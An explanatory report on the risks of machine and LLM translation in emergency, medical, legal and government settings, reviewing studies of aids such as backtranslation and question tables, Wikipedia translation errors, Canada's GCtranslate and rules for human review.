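*Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026) tested 442 words of earthquake instructions that GPT-4o had translated into Chinese and Spanish. Translation students in Melbourne and Tarragona read the instructions in their native language, without seeing the English, and answered questions about what they would do.

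| English instruction | Language | Problem in the translation | Right interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway (for shelter) | Spanish | "Door" instead of "doorway" | 44% |
| Do not use a doorway (for shelter) | Chinese | Doesn't mention the frame | 66% |
| Proceed cautiously (after stopping the car) | Spanish | Can mean "keep being careful" | 25% |
| Take cover | Chinese | A verb usually used of covering fire | 94% |

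The Chinese translation of "Drop to the ground" was also risky because it could mean either the right position or a dangerous face-down one, and answers split roughly evenly between the two. The military verb did little harm because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear. The most common misreading of "proceed cautiously" would only have led a driver to stay parked.

These percentages aren't error rates, because the researchers chose phrases that looked wrong and shortened the text to pack them together. They also had no comparison group reading a human translation or the English, so some of the wrong answers may come from the instructions themselves, since a line like "Do not use a doorway" is unclear even in English.

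The students received the English and corrected the translations, but only 13% of the Spanish group changed the word for "door". GPT-4o then revised its own work and wrote "door frame". Among the students who had left the error alone, 30% called this correct change unjustified, perhaps because they knew that it came from a machine. In the Chinese group, by contrast, GPT-4o's revised doorway instruction was still ambiguous, yet 44% of students thought it better than their own version and only 5% called it misleading or wrong. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its natural phrasing hid the vagueness. If translation students miss such errors with both texts in front of them, a quick comparison by a bilingual relative is a weak safeguard.

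Seeing the source doesn't guarantee a good judgement either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people source texts beside one of two translations, either one an LLM had written to be easy to read or one the researchers had revised to keep more of the source. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but the ratings showed no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Neither result supports the idea that readers always prefer smoother text. But consent forms and court judgments are closer to the difficult prose, so readers may not favour the more faithful translation there.

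### Current models and suspicious readers

The LLM translations in the earthquake study date from October 2024, and by April 2025 ChatGPT wrote "door frame" without special instructions. The errors in the 2018 and 2021 studies are older still. Newer models make fewer of the clumsy mistakes that lowered trust in the pilot. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), several readers said the translations lacked the signs they normally associate with AI writing. People who often used AI were no better at recognising AI translations. Most readers were pleasantly surprised by the quality, though they generally preferred the human version. The study measured preference, so it doesn't show how often readers misunderstood the story.

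*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) measures whether messages achieve their purpose, and it includes much newer systems, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, its users are simulated, so it can't show whether a person would have noticed the errors.

None of these experiments tested readers who expected the worst of the author. The museum visitors were helping a woman find her lost property, and the people in the chats were trying to reach an agreement, whereas police officers reading a suspect's posts are already suspicious. This may matter because the translators in the believability study doubted some grammatical sentences that made no sense in context, and "attack them" does make sense to an officer who is looking for attackers.

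Researchers could test this by showing officers the same mistranslated post, telling half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that a suspect did, and giving both groups a button that sends the original to an interpreter. If expectations matter, the officers who think a suspect wrote the post would press the button less often.

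## Tools that help people judge a translation they cannot read

A doctor who cannot reach an interpreter has to decide whether to trust a machine translation. Researchers have tested several software tools to help with this decision, nearly all designed for people who can read the original but not the translation.

### Five aids and a missing "not"

Suppose a nurse who reads no Spanish writes "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine", and the software produces *Tome ibuprofeno con este medicamento*. The Spanish is natural, but it tells the patient to take the two together. Each aid might show the nurse something like the following (the outputs are invented).

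| Aid | What the nurse sees | What the nurse has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | "Take ibuprofen with this medicine." | Whether the two English sentences mean the same |
| Quality estimation score | 0.71 out of 1 | Whether 0.71 is good enough |
| Highlighted error | **Tome** ibuprofeno con este medicamento | What *Tome* means |
| Explanation by an LLM | "The translation leaves out the negation, which reverses the instruction." | Whether the explanation is right |
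| Question table | "Should you take ibuprofen with this medicine?" Original: no. Translation: yes. | Whether the difference matters |

Quality scores and error highlights come from similar neural networks, trained on translations that people scored or marked for errors. The network compares the source sentence with its translation and predicts either one score for the whole translation or which words are wrong. A dropped "not" is hard to flag with both methods. The score may stay high because almost everything else in the sentence is correct, and only the words next to the missing one can be highlighted.

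Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed the question table, and suggest that it would fit well with teach-back. It works in four steps:

1. An LLM lists the separate facts in the source, and a second program discards any that the source contradicts.
2. Another LLM writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four for a sentence of 25 words.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
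4. The LLM answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation, and the reader looks for answers that differ.

The table can reveal an error only if one of its questions covers it. For example, "Which drug does the instruction mention?" has the same answer with or without the "not". No question covers material that the translation adds, because all the questions come from the source. When the researchers inserted errors into translations of COVID-19 text, reversals of meaning cut the overlap between the two sets of answers to 0.48, where 1 is perfect overlap. Harmful additions left it at 0.81, about the same as replacing a word with a synonym (0.82).

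Ki and colleagues also tried using the overlap as an automatic score, with no person reading the answers. On biomedical translations that professionals had annotated, a rule that accepted or rejected each translation by its score agreed with the professionals 76% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for three established quality estimation methods. But the rule disagreed with the professionals on 138 of the 141 errors they had marked critical and 2,102 of the 2,126 they had marked major. If those counts cover the same errors, the rule accepted almost every seriously flawed translation, and its 76% agreement came from accepting the many that were fine. The answers may be more useful to a person who reads them than the score is.

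### Two early trials of backtranslation

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote requests for web forms, such as a note to a hotel, to send in Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English as often as they liked while seeing different combinations of aids. Czech and Estonian speakers then rated the translations.

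With backtranslation alone, participants' average confidence was 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.61 without any aid. Raters scored overall quality at 4.24 with backtranslation and 4.17 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the translations were already good, which left little room for improvement. Revising a request with only the backtranslation as a guide also had a drawback, because the translation moved closer to the participants' English (up 0.33 points) while their English moved away from the original request (down 0.24). One participant saw that a Czech translation said a son was being taught "Englishman", and fixed it by writing "English language" instead of "English". Another changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date" and got a worse translation.

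Highlighting the suspect words lowered confidence to 2.84 and didn't improve the translations. The program that chose the words was weak, so this was a poor test of highlighting in general.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They did this first without help, then judged the same sentences again. The second time, 35 physicians had a backtranslation and 30 had a quality estimate in words, such as "retains most of the meaning".

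The researchers scored each physician from −100 to 100, adding points for right decisions and subtracting them for wrong ones. Decisions made with more confidence gained or lost more points. The quality estimate raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. But the results were very different for translations that bilingual physicians had rated as risky.

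| English sentence | Risk from the Chinese translation | Right decision with backtranslation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epilepsy diagnosis with three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

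The quality estimation program's ratings help explain the gap, since it put only two of the nine riskiest translations in its lowest category and rated another two as consistent with the source. Backtranslation made physicians better at rejecting bad translations but worse than the quality estimation group at accepting good ones, presumably because a clumsy backtranslation can make a sound translation look suspect. In a hospital, rejecting a good translation may be a better mistake than accepting a bad one. Yet physicians had less confidence in backtranslation, even though it caught more of the dangerous errors. When Mehandru and colleagues asked how confident they were in using each tool at work, backtranslation averaged 1.6 out of 5 and quality estimation 2.6.

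Every physician judged the sentences unaided first, and no group judged them twice without an aid, so some of the improvement could have come from judging the sentences a second time. The comparison between the two aids doesn't have this problem.

Backtranslation reassured people in the first trial but alarmed the physicians in the second. One likely reason is that the physicians couldn't reword anything. Someone who can reword a message until the backtranslation looks right will naturally end up confident.

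### The 2025 comparison of four aids

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and dropped one who failed the attention checks. Each participant saw 20 sentences about COVID-19 with their Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Half of the translations were unsafe. Participants decided once without help and then again with one of four aids, with 18 people per aid.

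| Aid | Right before the aid | Right with the aid | Changed from right to wrong | Safe translations judged correctly with the aid | Unsafe translations judged correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| LLM explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

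People who used the question table had the best final accuracy, but they were also the most accurate before seeing it. Backtranslation improved accuracy about as much as the question table did (11.3 points against 10.6), and the difference in final accuracy between the two could be due to chance. Most translation apps already offer backtranslation with one click, so it is a practical option for people who don't have a question table.

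Without help, participants correctly judged 73% of the safe translations but only 51% of the unsafe ones, about the same as guessing. Every aid improved their judgment of the unsafe ones, but even with the question table they would have shared nearly a third of them.

Some changes from right to wrong also matter more than others. Of the 48 such changes among people who read LLM explanations, 31 were decisions to hold back a safe translation that the reader had first been ready to share. These waste a reviewer's time but hurt nobody. Readers switched from holding back an unsafe translation to sharing it between 12 and 17 times in each group, out of about 180 decisions, so none of the aids stands out as especially dangerous on this measure.

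Highlighting did worst for the reason the nurse's example suggests. The marks were on the Spanish text, and one participant complained that the aid gave no idea what the marked words meant. The weakness of LLM explanations was that people tended to accept them. "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish", one participant wrote. The explanations came from Llama-3 70B, which is far behind today's models. Explanations from a current model would presumably be right more often, and so would readers who simply follow them, though those readers would also follow the wrong ones. The ranking of these four aids may therefore already be out of date.

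### How far the results carry

The Spanish sentences were human translations, 15 of which GPT-4o had altered on purpose, rather than ordinary machine translations. Most of the unsafe ones reversed the meaning, for example by changing a word to its opposite. Only one had a harmful addition, the kind of error that is hardest to find with question tables. Real machine translations can also be vague or slightly wrong in several places at once, which is harder to judge than one clear reversal.

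The error rate was also unrealistic. In the 2019 hospital study by Khoong and colleagues, about 2% of the sentences Google translated into Spanish could have caused significant harm. The next table applies the question table's results to 1,000 sentences at each error rate. This assumes that people would catch the same share of unsafe translations and hold back the same share of safe ones.

| | Half of translations unsafe | 2% of translations unsafe |
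|---|---|---|
| Unsafe translations held back | 344 | 14 |
| Unsafe translations shared | 156 | 6 |
| Safe translations held back | 76 | 149 |
| Share of held-back translations that are unsafe | 82% | 9% |

At the realistic rate of 20 unsafe translations in 1,000, someone who shared everything would be right 98% of the time, compared with about 85% for someone using the question table, but would let through all 20 unsafe translations instead of 6. With the table, a bilingual reviewer would have to read 163 sentences, rather than all 1,000, to catch the other 14. The table therefore makes much more sense for deciding what a reviewer should read than as the last check before a patient gets the text. People who see an unsafe translation only once in 50 sentences would probably also become less careful than these participants were.

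Five bilingual annotators first labelled 40 candidate sentences as safe or unsafe, with only moderate agreement (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ki and colleagues kept the 20 on which the annotators agreed most, which made the task easier by leaving out the hardest cases. Even so, on average one annotator in five would have shared the remaining "unsafe" translations, so some participants who chose to share them made the same judgement as a bilingual annotator.

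The trial covered only translation from English into Spanish, a language pair that software handles well in both directions. Spanish also has many words that an English speaker can recognise, such as *ibuprofeno*. With a low-resource language, the backtranslation would introduce more errors of its own, and these would also appear in the question table.

### When the backtranslation repairs the error

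A backtranslation can also hide an error by correcting it. The nurse's faulty Spanish lacked the *no* that would have warned the patient against combining two drugs. In English, such warnings are much more common than instructions to combine drugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Do not take" is 99 times as likely as "Take" at the start of such a sentence, judging by English text alone. In a strong system, the lack of a Spanish *no* multiplies the odds of "Take" by 1,000, so "Take" is more likely by about 10 to 1. In a weaker system, it multiplies them by only 50, so "Do not take" is still more likely by about 2 to 1. With the weaker system, the nurse sees exactly the sentence she wrote, while the patient reads the opposite.

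Translating a text back into English can fail to reveal an error caused by an ambiguous English word, even with a strong system. In the 2019 hospital study, "hold the kidney medicine" became "keep taking kidney medicine" in Chinese. If a Spanish translation made the same mistake with *mantener*, which can mean either "keep" or "hold", the software could translate it back as "hold the kidney medicine", and the doctor would see a perfect match.

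Ki and colleagues, who built AskQE, argued that a good system was unlikely to hide errors in this way. To test this, they inserted serious errors into translations in five languages, had Google Translate turn the results back into English, and asked GPT-4 whether each error was still recognisable. GPT-4 recognised 88% of additions, 87% of omissions and 90% of reversals or similar changes, so about one serious error in eight disappeared. Omissions in Tagalog disappeared most often, at 17%. The researchers found these results reassuring, but a check that loses about one serious error in eight before anyone reads the backtranslation is a weak safeguard for medical instructions. The question table has the same gap because it takes its answers from the backtranslation.

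Still, people probably miss most errors because they overlook a visible difference or think it doesn't matter, not because the backtranslation repaired the error. In the 2025 trial, people with a backtranslation would have shared 38% of the unsafe translations. If about 12% of the errors had vanished in the backtranslation, as in the AskQE test, repair would explain only a minority of those misses.

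### The reader who has only the translation

The Israeli officers who read "attack them" in 2017 could read the translation but not the original, the reverse of the nurse's position, so they could not have used most of these aids in their usual form. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that backtranslation would not suit someone who reads only the target language, and describe how the other aids would have to change.

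Highlighting should become more useful, because the officer can read the marked words. An LLM could write its explanation in the officer's language. The question table is harder to adapt. The researchers suggest taking one set of answers from the translation and the other from a backtranslated version of the source. For an independent check, the second text would have to be a fresh translation of the original into the officer's language, so the table would compare two machine translations. According to Quartz, Google translated the builder's caption as "become them". The question "What does the writer want to happen to them?" would have had an alarming answer from one translation and no sensible answer from Google's, which would have been a good reason to find an Arabic reader. The comparison wouldn't have helped if both systems had made the same mistake.

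Carpuat and colleagues cite studies in which highlighting the key words in both texts, or showing translations from two systems, helped people get the gist of a foreign text. But Deng and colleagues point out that several studies of this kind measured how well people thought they had understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood. They also warn that the mere presence of extra information can raise trust, even when that information indicates that the translation is wrong.

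Showing the original beside the translation is the easiest aid to provide and one of the weakest. After their experiment with difficult prose, Mao and colleagues distinguish seeing a source from being able to evaluate it, and suggest that an interface should point out what the translation has changed.

*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a task closer to the officer's problem. Participants see a machine-translated passage and a question that another program will answer from it. They choose which sentences a professional should retranslate, and their reward drops if they pick ones that were already good enough. The study compares people with different language proficiency and different kinds of explanation. A police version could ask officers which posts to send to an Arabic reader, with a penalty for each one, and would test the decision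 that went wrong in 2017.

### Models that rate their own confidence

A translation system could help the nurse and the officer in the same way, by warning them when it is unsure. Its internal probabilities are a poor basis for such a warning. For example, a model that gives the Spanish words *pastillas* and *comprimidos* a probability of 50% each as translations of "tablets" is unsure which to choose, even though both are correct.

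Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two open LLMs, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, to mark uncertain parts of their own translations. The translations were from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and human annotators had marked the errors in them. Separate prompts asked each model to list those parts, or to rate every word with a number or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts didn't reveal that the translation was the model's own, in case that biased its ratings.

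The methods performed poorly on a score that combines the share of errors flagged with the share of flags that were right, where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.23, and the best method averaged 0.17 with Llama3-70B, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.17 would mean that the model missed five of every six errors and that five of every six warnings were false. Words that Llama3-70B rated as doubtful were also right more often than its ratings implied, so a tool that displayed the ratings would raise many false alarms, and nurses would soon learn to ignore it.

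The internal probabilities did about as badly. The annotators had also marked minor faults, which a model could reasonably let pass. Both models date from 2024, so a current one may do better. The models' stated confidence had little or no correlation with their internal probabilities, so each may catch errors that the other misses, and a tool that combines them may work better than either alone.

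## Human review of machine translations

Backtranslation and question tables work best for choosing which translations a bilingual person should read. Some organisations instead have a person check every translation, while others publish the software's output without review. The most detailed figures on what reviewers change come from a project that translates Wikipedia articles.

### What reviewers changed in 119 Wikipedia articles

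The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. Software, now usually an LLM, writes a draft. The translator then checks the text and its citations and publishes the article under their own account. In three years, 80 translators published about 10,000 articles this way.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reported on the process in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). In late 2025, OKA compared the AI drafts of 119 articles, in ten language pairs, with the published versions. Work on the articles had taken 1,068 hours, about nine per article. Translators had changed 27% of the AI's text. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses in the original article, such as outdated phrasing. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

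So only about four to six of every 100 corrections restored the meaning, depending on whether the original article's own faults count as errors. The other corrections presumably improved the article, but a reviewer busy with wording and formatting can easily miss the few errors of meaning.

The study also counted only the errors that translators caught. Any fluent mistranslation they missed is part of the 73% that nobody changed. So the figures are good evidence that AI drafts need review, as Zimmermann concludes, but they don't measure how well the review worked.

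Better machine drafts have changed the work of human reviewers. The translation agency Multilingual Connections told the Taipei Times (2023) that when it tried machine translation on extracts from law enforcement interviews, much of the output was nonsense and using it wouldn't have saved any time. Zimmermann writes that LLMs now produce clearer first drafts, so OKA's translators spend less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking facts, which is still the slowest step.

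### Invented content and the new restrictions

By spring 2026, Wikipedia editors had found content in some OKA translations that the cited sources didn't support. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye, a French noble family, that cited a specific page of a book. Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found nothing about the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text. To avoid picking only bad examples, Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found errors there too.

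Some of these errors were easy to spot. Anyone who compared the two articles would see an added paragraph, for example. Zimmermann concedes that some translators clearly hadn't read their own output. In the worst case, he says, a translator deliberately added content that wasn't in the original, with an irrelevant citation, and the AI draft made this easier to overlook. He sees more risk in translators who start acting as editors than in translation itself.

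The editors still allowed OKA's translations, but decided that an OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked after one more example. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Any work kept this way has a person who answers for it, unlike Facebook's translation of the Palestinian builder's post.

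Zimmermann replied that editors had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles, usually for problems in a small part of the text. This is weak reassurance, because the figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Lebleu's spot check suggests a higher rate, but it covered only a few articles. Zimmermann also objected that the restrictions apply only to OKA's translators.

OKA has tightened its rules, and translators may now translate a sentence only if they have checked that its cited sources support it. They also run the finished draft through a second LLM, which compares it with the original and lists possible discrepancies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that early results were very promising, though he accepts that AI can't be trusted to check AI on its own. The second model should at least be good at finding added paragraphs.

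Pay and pace may matter as much as the rules. 404 Media found an OKA job posting that offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for full-time work. The posting listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, which allows two to eight hours per article in a 40-hour week. The 119 articles in OKA's study took an average of nine hours each. Zimmermann says OKA pays by the hour and has no fixed quota, and that the problem cases often involved unusually high output for the time spent. Even so, a new translator who reads "5-20 articles per week" will probably try to work at that speed.

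Some translators also lacked the language skills for the job. According to a Wikipedia page on the dispute, many had very poor English and either didn't read their work or couldn't see the problems. Zimmermann mentions that a translator in Latin America might translate a French article into English, which could mean working between two foreign languages. Such a translator may understand the French well and still miss a subtle mistake in the English.

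### Canada's GCtranslate

The Canadian government works in English and French and employs 1,300 people to translate its documents. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, May 2025) reported that demand for official translation was falling even though the government was producing more text. Public servants had turned to free online tools, sometimes for potentially sensitive material. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, an official who worked on the government's response, says staff had grown impatient with waiting days or weeks for a translation.

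The Canadian government responded with GCtranslate, an AI tool that translates between English and French. Its Translation Bureau supplied its own bilingual texts to train the tool, and staff can use it for information up to "Protected B", a security level for sensitive but unclassified material. After a trial in seven departments and agencies, the roll-out to the whole public service began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). By June the tool had translated more than 300 million words.

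Under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, departments should use GCtranslate by default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For everything else, the notice strongly recommends a review but doesn't require one.

The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* suggests a better test. It advises staff to consider whether an error could, for example, endanger someone's health, lead to legal action or violate someone's language rights. If so, a professional should review the translation or translate the text themselves. A notice telling laboratory staff how to handle a chemical spill is internal and arguably routine, so a department could use GCtranslate for it without a professional check.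 Under the Bureau's test, the notice would need a professional, because a dropped "not" could lead to an injury.

In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. Earlier that year, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, had credited the tool with improving the speed and accuracy of translation. They could both be right, because a tool trained on government texts may well be more accurate than the free websites it replaces and still make many mistakes at this volume. To judge the tool, the public would need to know how many of the errors changed the meaning and how many reached a reader before anyone corrected them.

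Professional translators couldn't realistically check all of the tool's output. If one reviewer can check 5,000 words a day and works 220 days a year (both figures are assumptions), reviewing 300 million words would take about 270 reviewers a full year. That is roughly a fifth of the government's translation staff, and the tool reached 300 million words before most departments had it. The Bureau is also shrinking. In October, The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reported that a federal union was protesting against cuts there.

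For routine text, the reviewer is therefore usually the employee who pasted it in. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) reminds staff that careful review remains essential. A bilingual employee can review a translation carefully, but one who reads only English can't, like the nurse who can't read her patient's instructions. Toh says people use the tool for everyday texts that never went to the Bureau, so the alternative for many of these texts was probably a free website or no translation at all.

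Canada's courts have been more cautious. The Supreme Court's registry tried machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies, according to National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*.

### NHK's subtitles and other unreviewed translations

Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, stopped its automatic multilingual subtitles in February 2025 after a single error. The service relied on Google Translate, according to The Professional Interpreter's blog post *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). The software had called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, by their Chinese name, Diaoyu.

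Both names refer to the same islands, so a bilingual reviewer who checked only whether the subtitle identified the right place might have approved it. The mistake was that Japan's national broadcaster appeared to use the name preferred by the other side in a territorial dispute. To spot it, a reviewer needs to know the politics and NHK's policy as well as the language. NHK responded by dropping the service. A list of fixed translations for sensitive names would have been an easy way to prevent this error, but such a list can only include names that someone has thought of in advance.

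Since 2023, the discussion site Reddit has automatically translated its content into languages such as French, German and Spanish without expert review. The company said this contributed to a 44% rise in its user base in a year, according to BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings*.

Most Reddit posts are low-stakes, and nobody could pay people to check them all. Similarly, Colliander reports that Zimmermann told the BBC that AI translation without a human is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. But the Facebook caption that led to an arrest in 2017 was also an ordinary social media post. It became dangerous because the police acted on it, which no one could have predicted from the post.

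### The American hospital rule

American hospitals have a stricter rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued regulations under it that cover machine translation for the first time. A qualified human translator must review the output if any one of three conditions applies:

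- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one of the three conditions. "Hold the kidney medicine", which was mistranslated into Chinese as "keep taking" it, arguably meets all three. A hospital can't simply ask a bilingual receptionist to check the translation, because the reviewer must be a qualified translator, with demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and the ability to translate without omissions or additions.

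The rule doesn't specify how the translator should carry out the review, how long it should take or how to measure its quality. A hospital could comply by having a translator glance at a fluent page. It could also avoid the review by handing out the English sheet and relying on an interpreter.

The hospital rule remained in force through 2025, although the politics around it changed. In March, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order on access to federal services for people with limited English. In July, Justice Department guidance encouraged federal agencies to consider responsible use of AI and machine translation, but it doesn't override the hospital rule. In October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations that dealt with gender identity, but not the translation requirement. Repealing the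 requirement would normally take formal rule-making with public comment, so a government that wants less multilingual service could more easily leave it in place and seldom enforce it.

The American and Canadian rules both require a professional where a mistake would matter most. Canada's rule covers a government's own documents, while the American rule protects patients but doesn't apply to the many agencies that write to people about benefits, taxes or immigration. The standard for those agencies is "responsible use," which is far looser than a required check by a qualified translator.

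Software companies also set some limits. In 2023, OpenAI pointed the Taipei Times to policies that barred using its models for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. Such a policy could restrict an asylum official, but it wouldn't stop a witness from translating his own letter with ChatGPT, as YR did.

### How often reviewers miss errors

None of these rules helps much if the reviewer misses the error. Assessors at the annual translation competition found only 21% of the errors that skilled professionals marked, and only 13% of the Spanish-reading students in the earthquake study corrected the word "door". Both groups had been assigned to review translations. Someone checking their thirtieth discharge sheet of the day might well do worse, though a professional medical translator should do better than a student.

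The next table shows how reviewers with different levels of skill would do on 1,000 translated sentences. It assumes that 20 of the sentences could cause serious harm, the same rate as for Spanish in the 2019 hospital study.

| Share of harmful errors each reviewer catches | Errors left after one reviewer | Errors left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 16 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

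The last column assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That is optimistic for fluent mistranslations. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second catches few additional ones.

Two reviewers can also help an organisation estimate how many errors remain. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same text separately. Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 of them are on both lists. Ben found half of the errors Ana found, so he probably catches about half of all errors. Since he found 10, the text probably contained about 20. Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Here too, errors that are hard for everyone to spot make the estimate too low. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. OKA could have used this method on some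 of its 119 articles to estimate how many errors its translators missed.

A cheaper way to check reviewers is to plant errors. A hospital could alter a few sentences in the texts it sends for review, count how many the reviewers correct, and fix the rest. The counts would show which reviewers need more time. Researchers already make such sentences for experiments.

Reviewing probably gets harder as the software improves. When a draft is clumsy, reviewers have to work out what the original meant. OKA's translators changed more than a quarter of the text, so they had a constant reason to read closely. At an error rate of 2%, many reviewers would start to skim.

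### The cost of checking

Cheap machine translation also makes it more tempting to drop the reviewer. Suppose a human translation of a page costs $60 and a second person's check costs $20 (invented prices). Skipping the check saves a quarter of the total. If a machine produces the first draft for almost nothing, skipping the check saves nearly the whole cost. According to Colliander, Zimmermann told the BBC that dropping the human has become a serious option and a real temptation throughout the industry.

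Fewer people may also be willing to check translations. Colliander reports that in a survey by the Swedish union DIK, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get work, and 46% said it was pushing down pay. A third had changed careers or were considering it. This is one union's survey in one country. Reviewers need the same skills as translators and usually acquire them by translating, so if entry-level work disappears, there may be too few experienced reviewers in ten years.

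Low-resource languages already have too few qualified translators, and software makes the most errors in them. Canada's Translation Bureau plans to explore AI for Indigenous languages, for which it will have no corpus comparable to its English and French one. A rule that requires a qualified translator is much easier to meet in French than in a language with a few thousand speakers, where the few people who could check a text may have other jobs.

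The National Library of Wales tried to reduce the amount of checking when it set out to add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music to the Welsh Wikipedia. The library's *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project that keeps a person accountable for all the content but takes the fact boxes directly from Wikidata, a multilingual database that already holds the information in Welsh. The fact boxes need no translation, so reviewers can't miss a mistranslation there. Hospitals that use professionally translated templates could similarly let clinicians fill in only the numbers for doses and dates.
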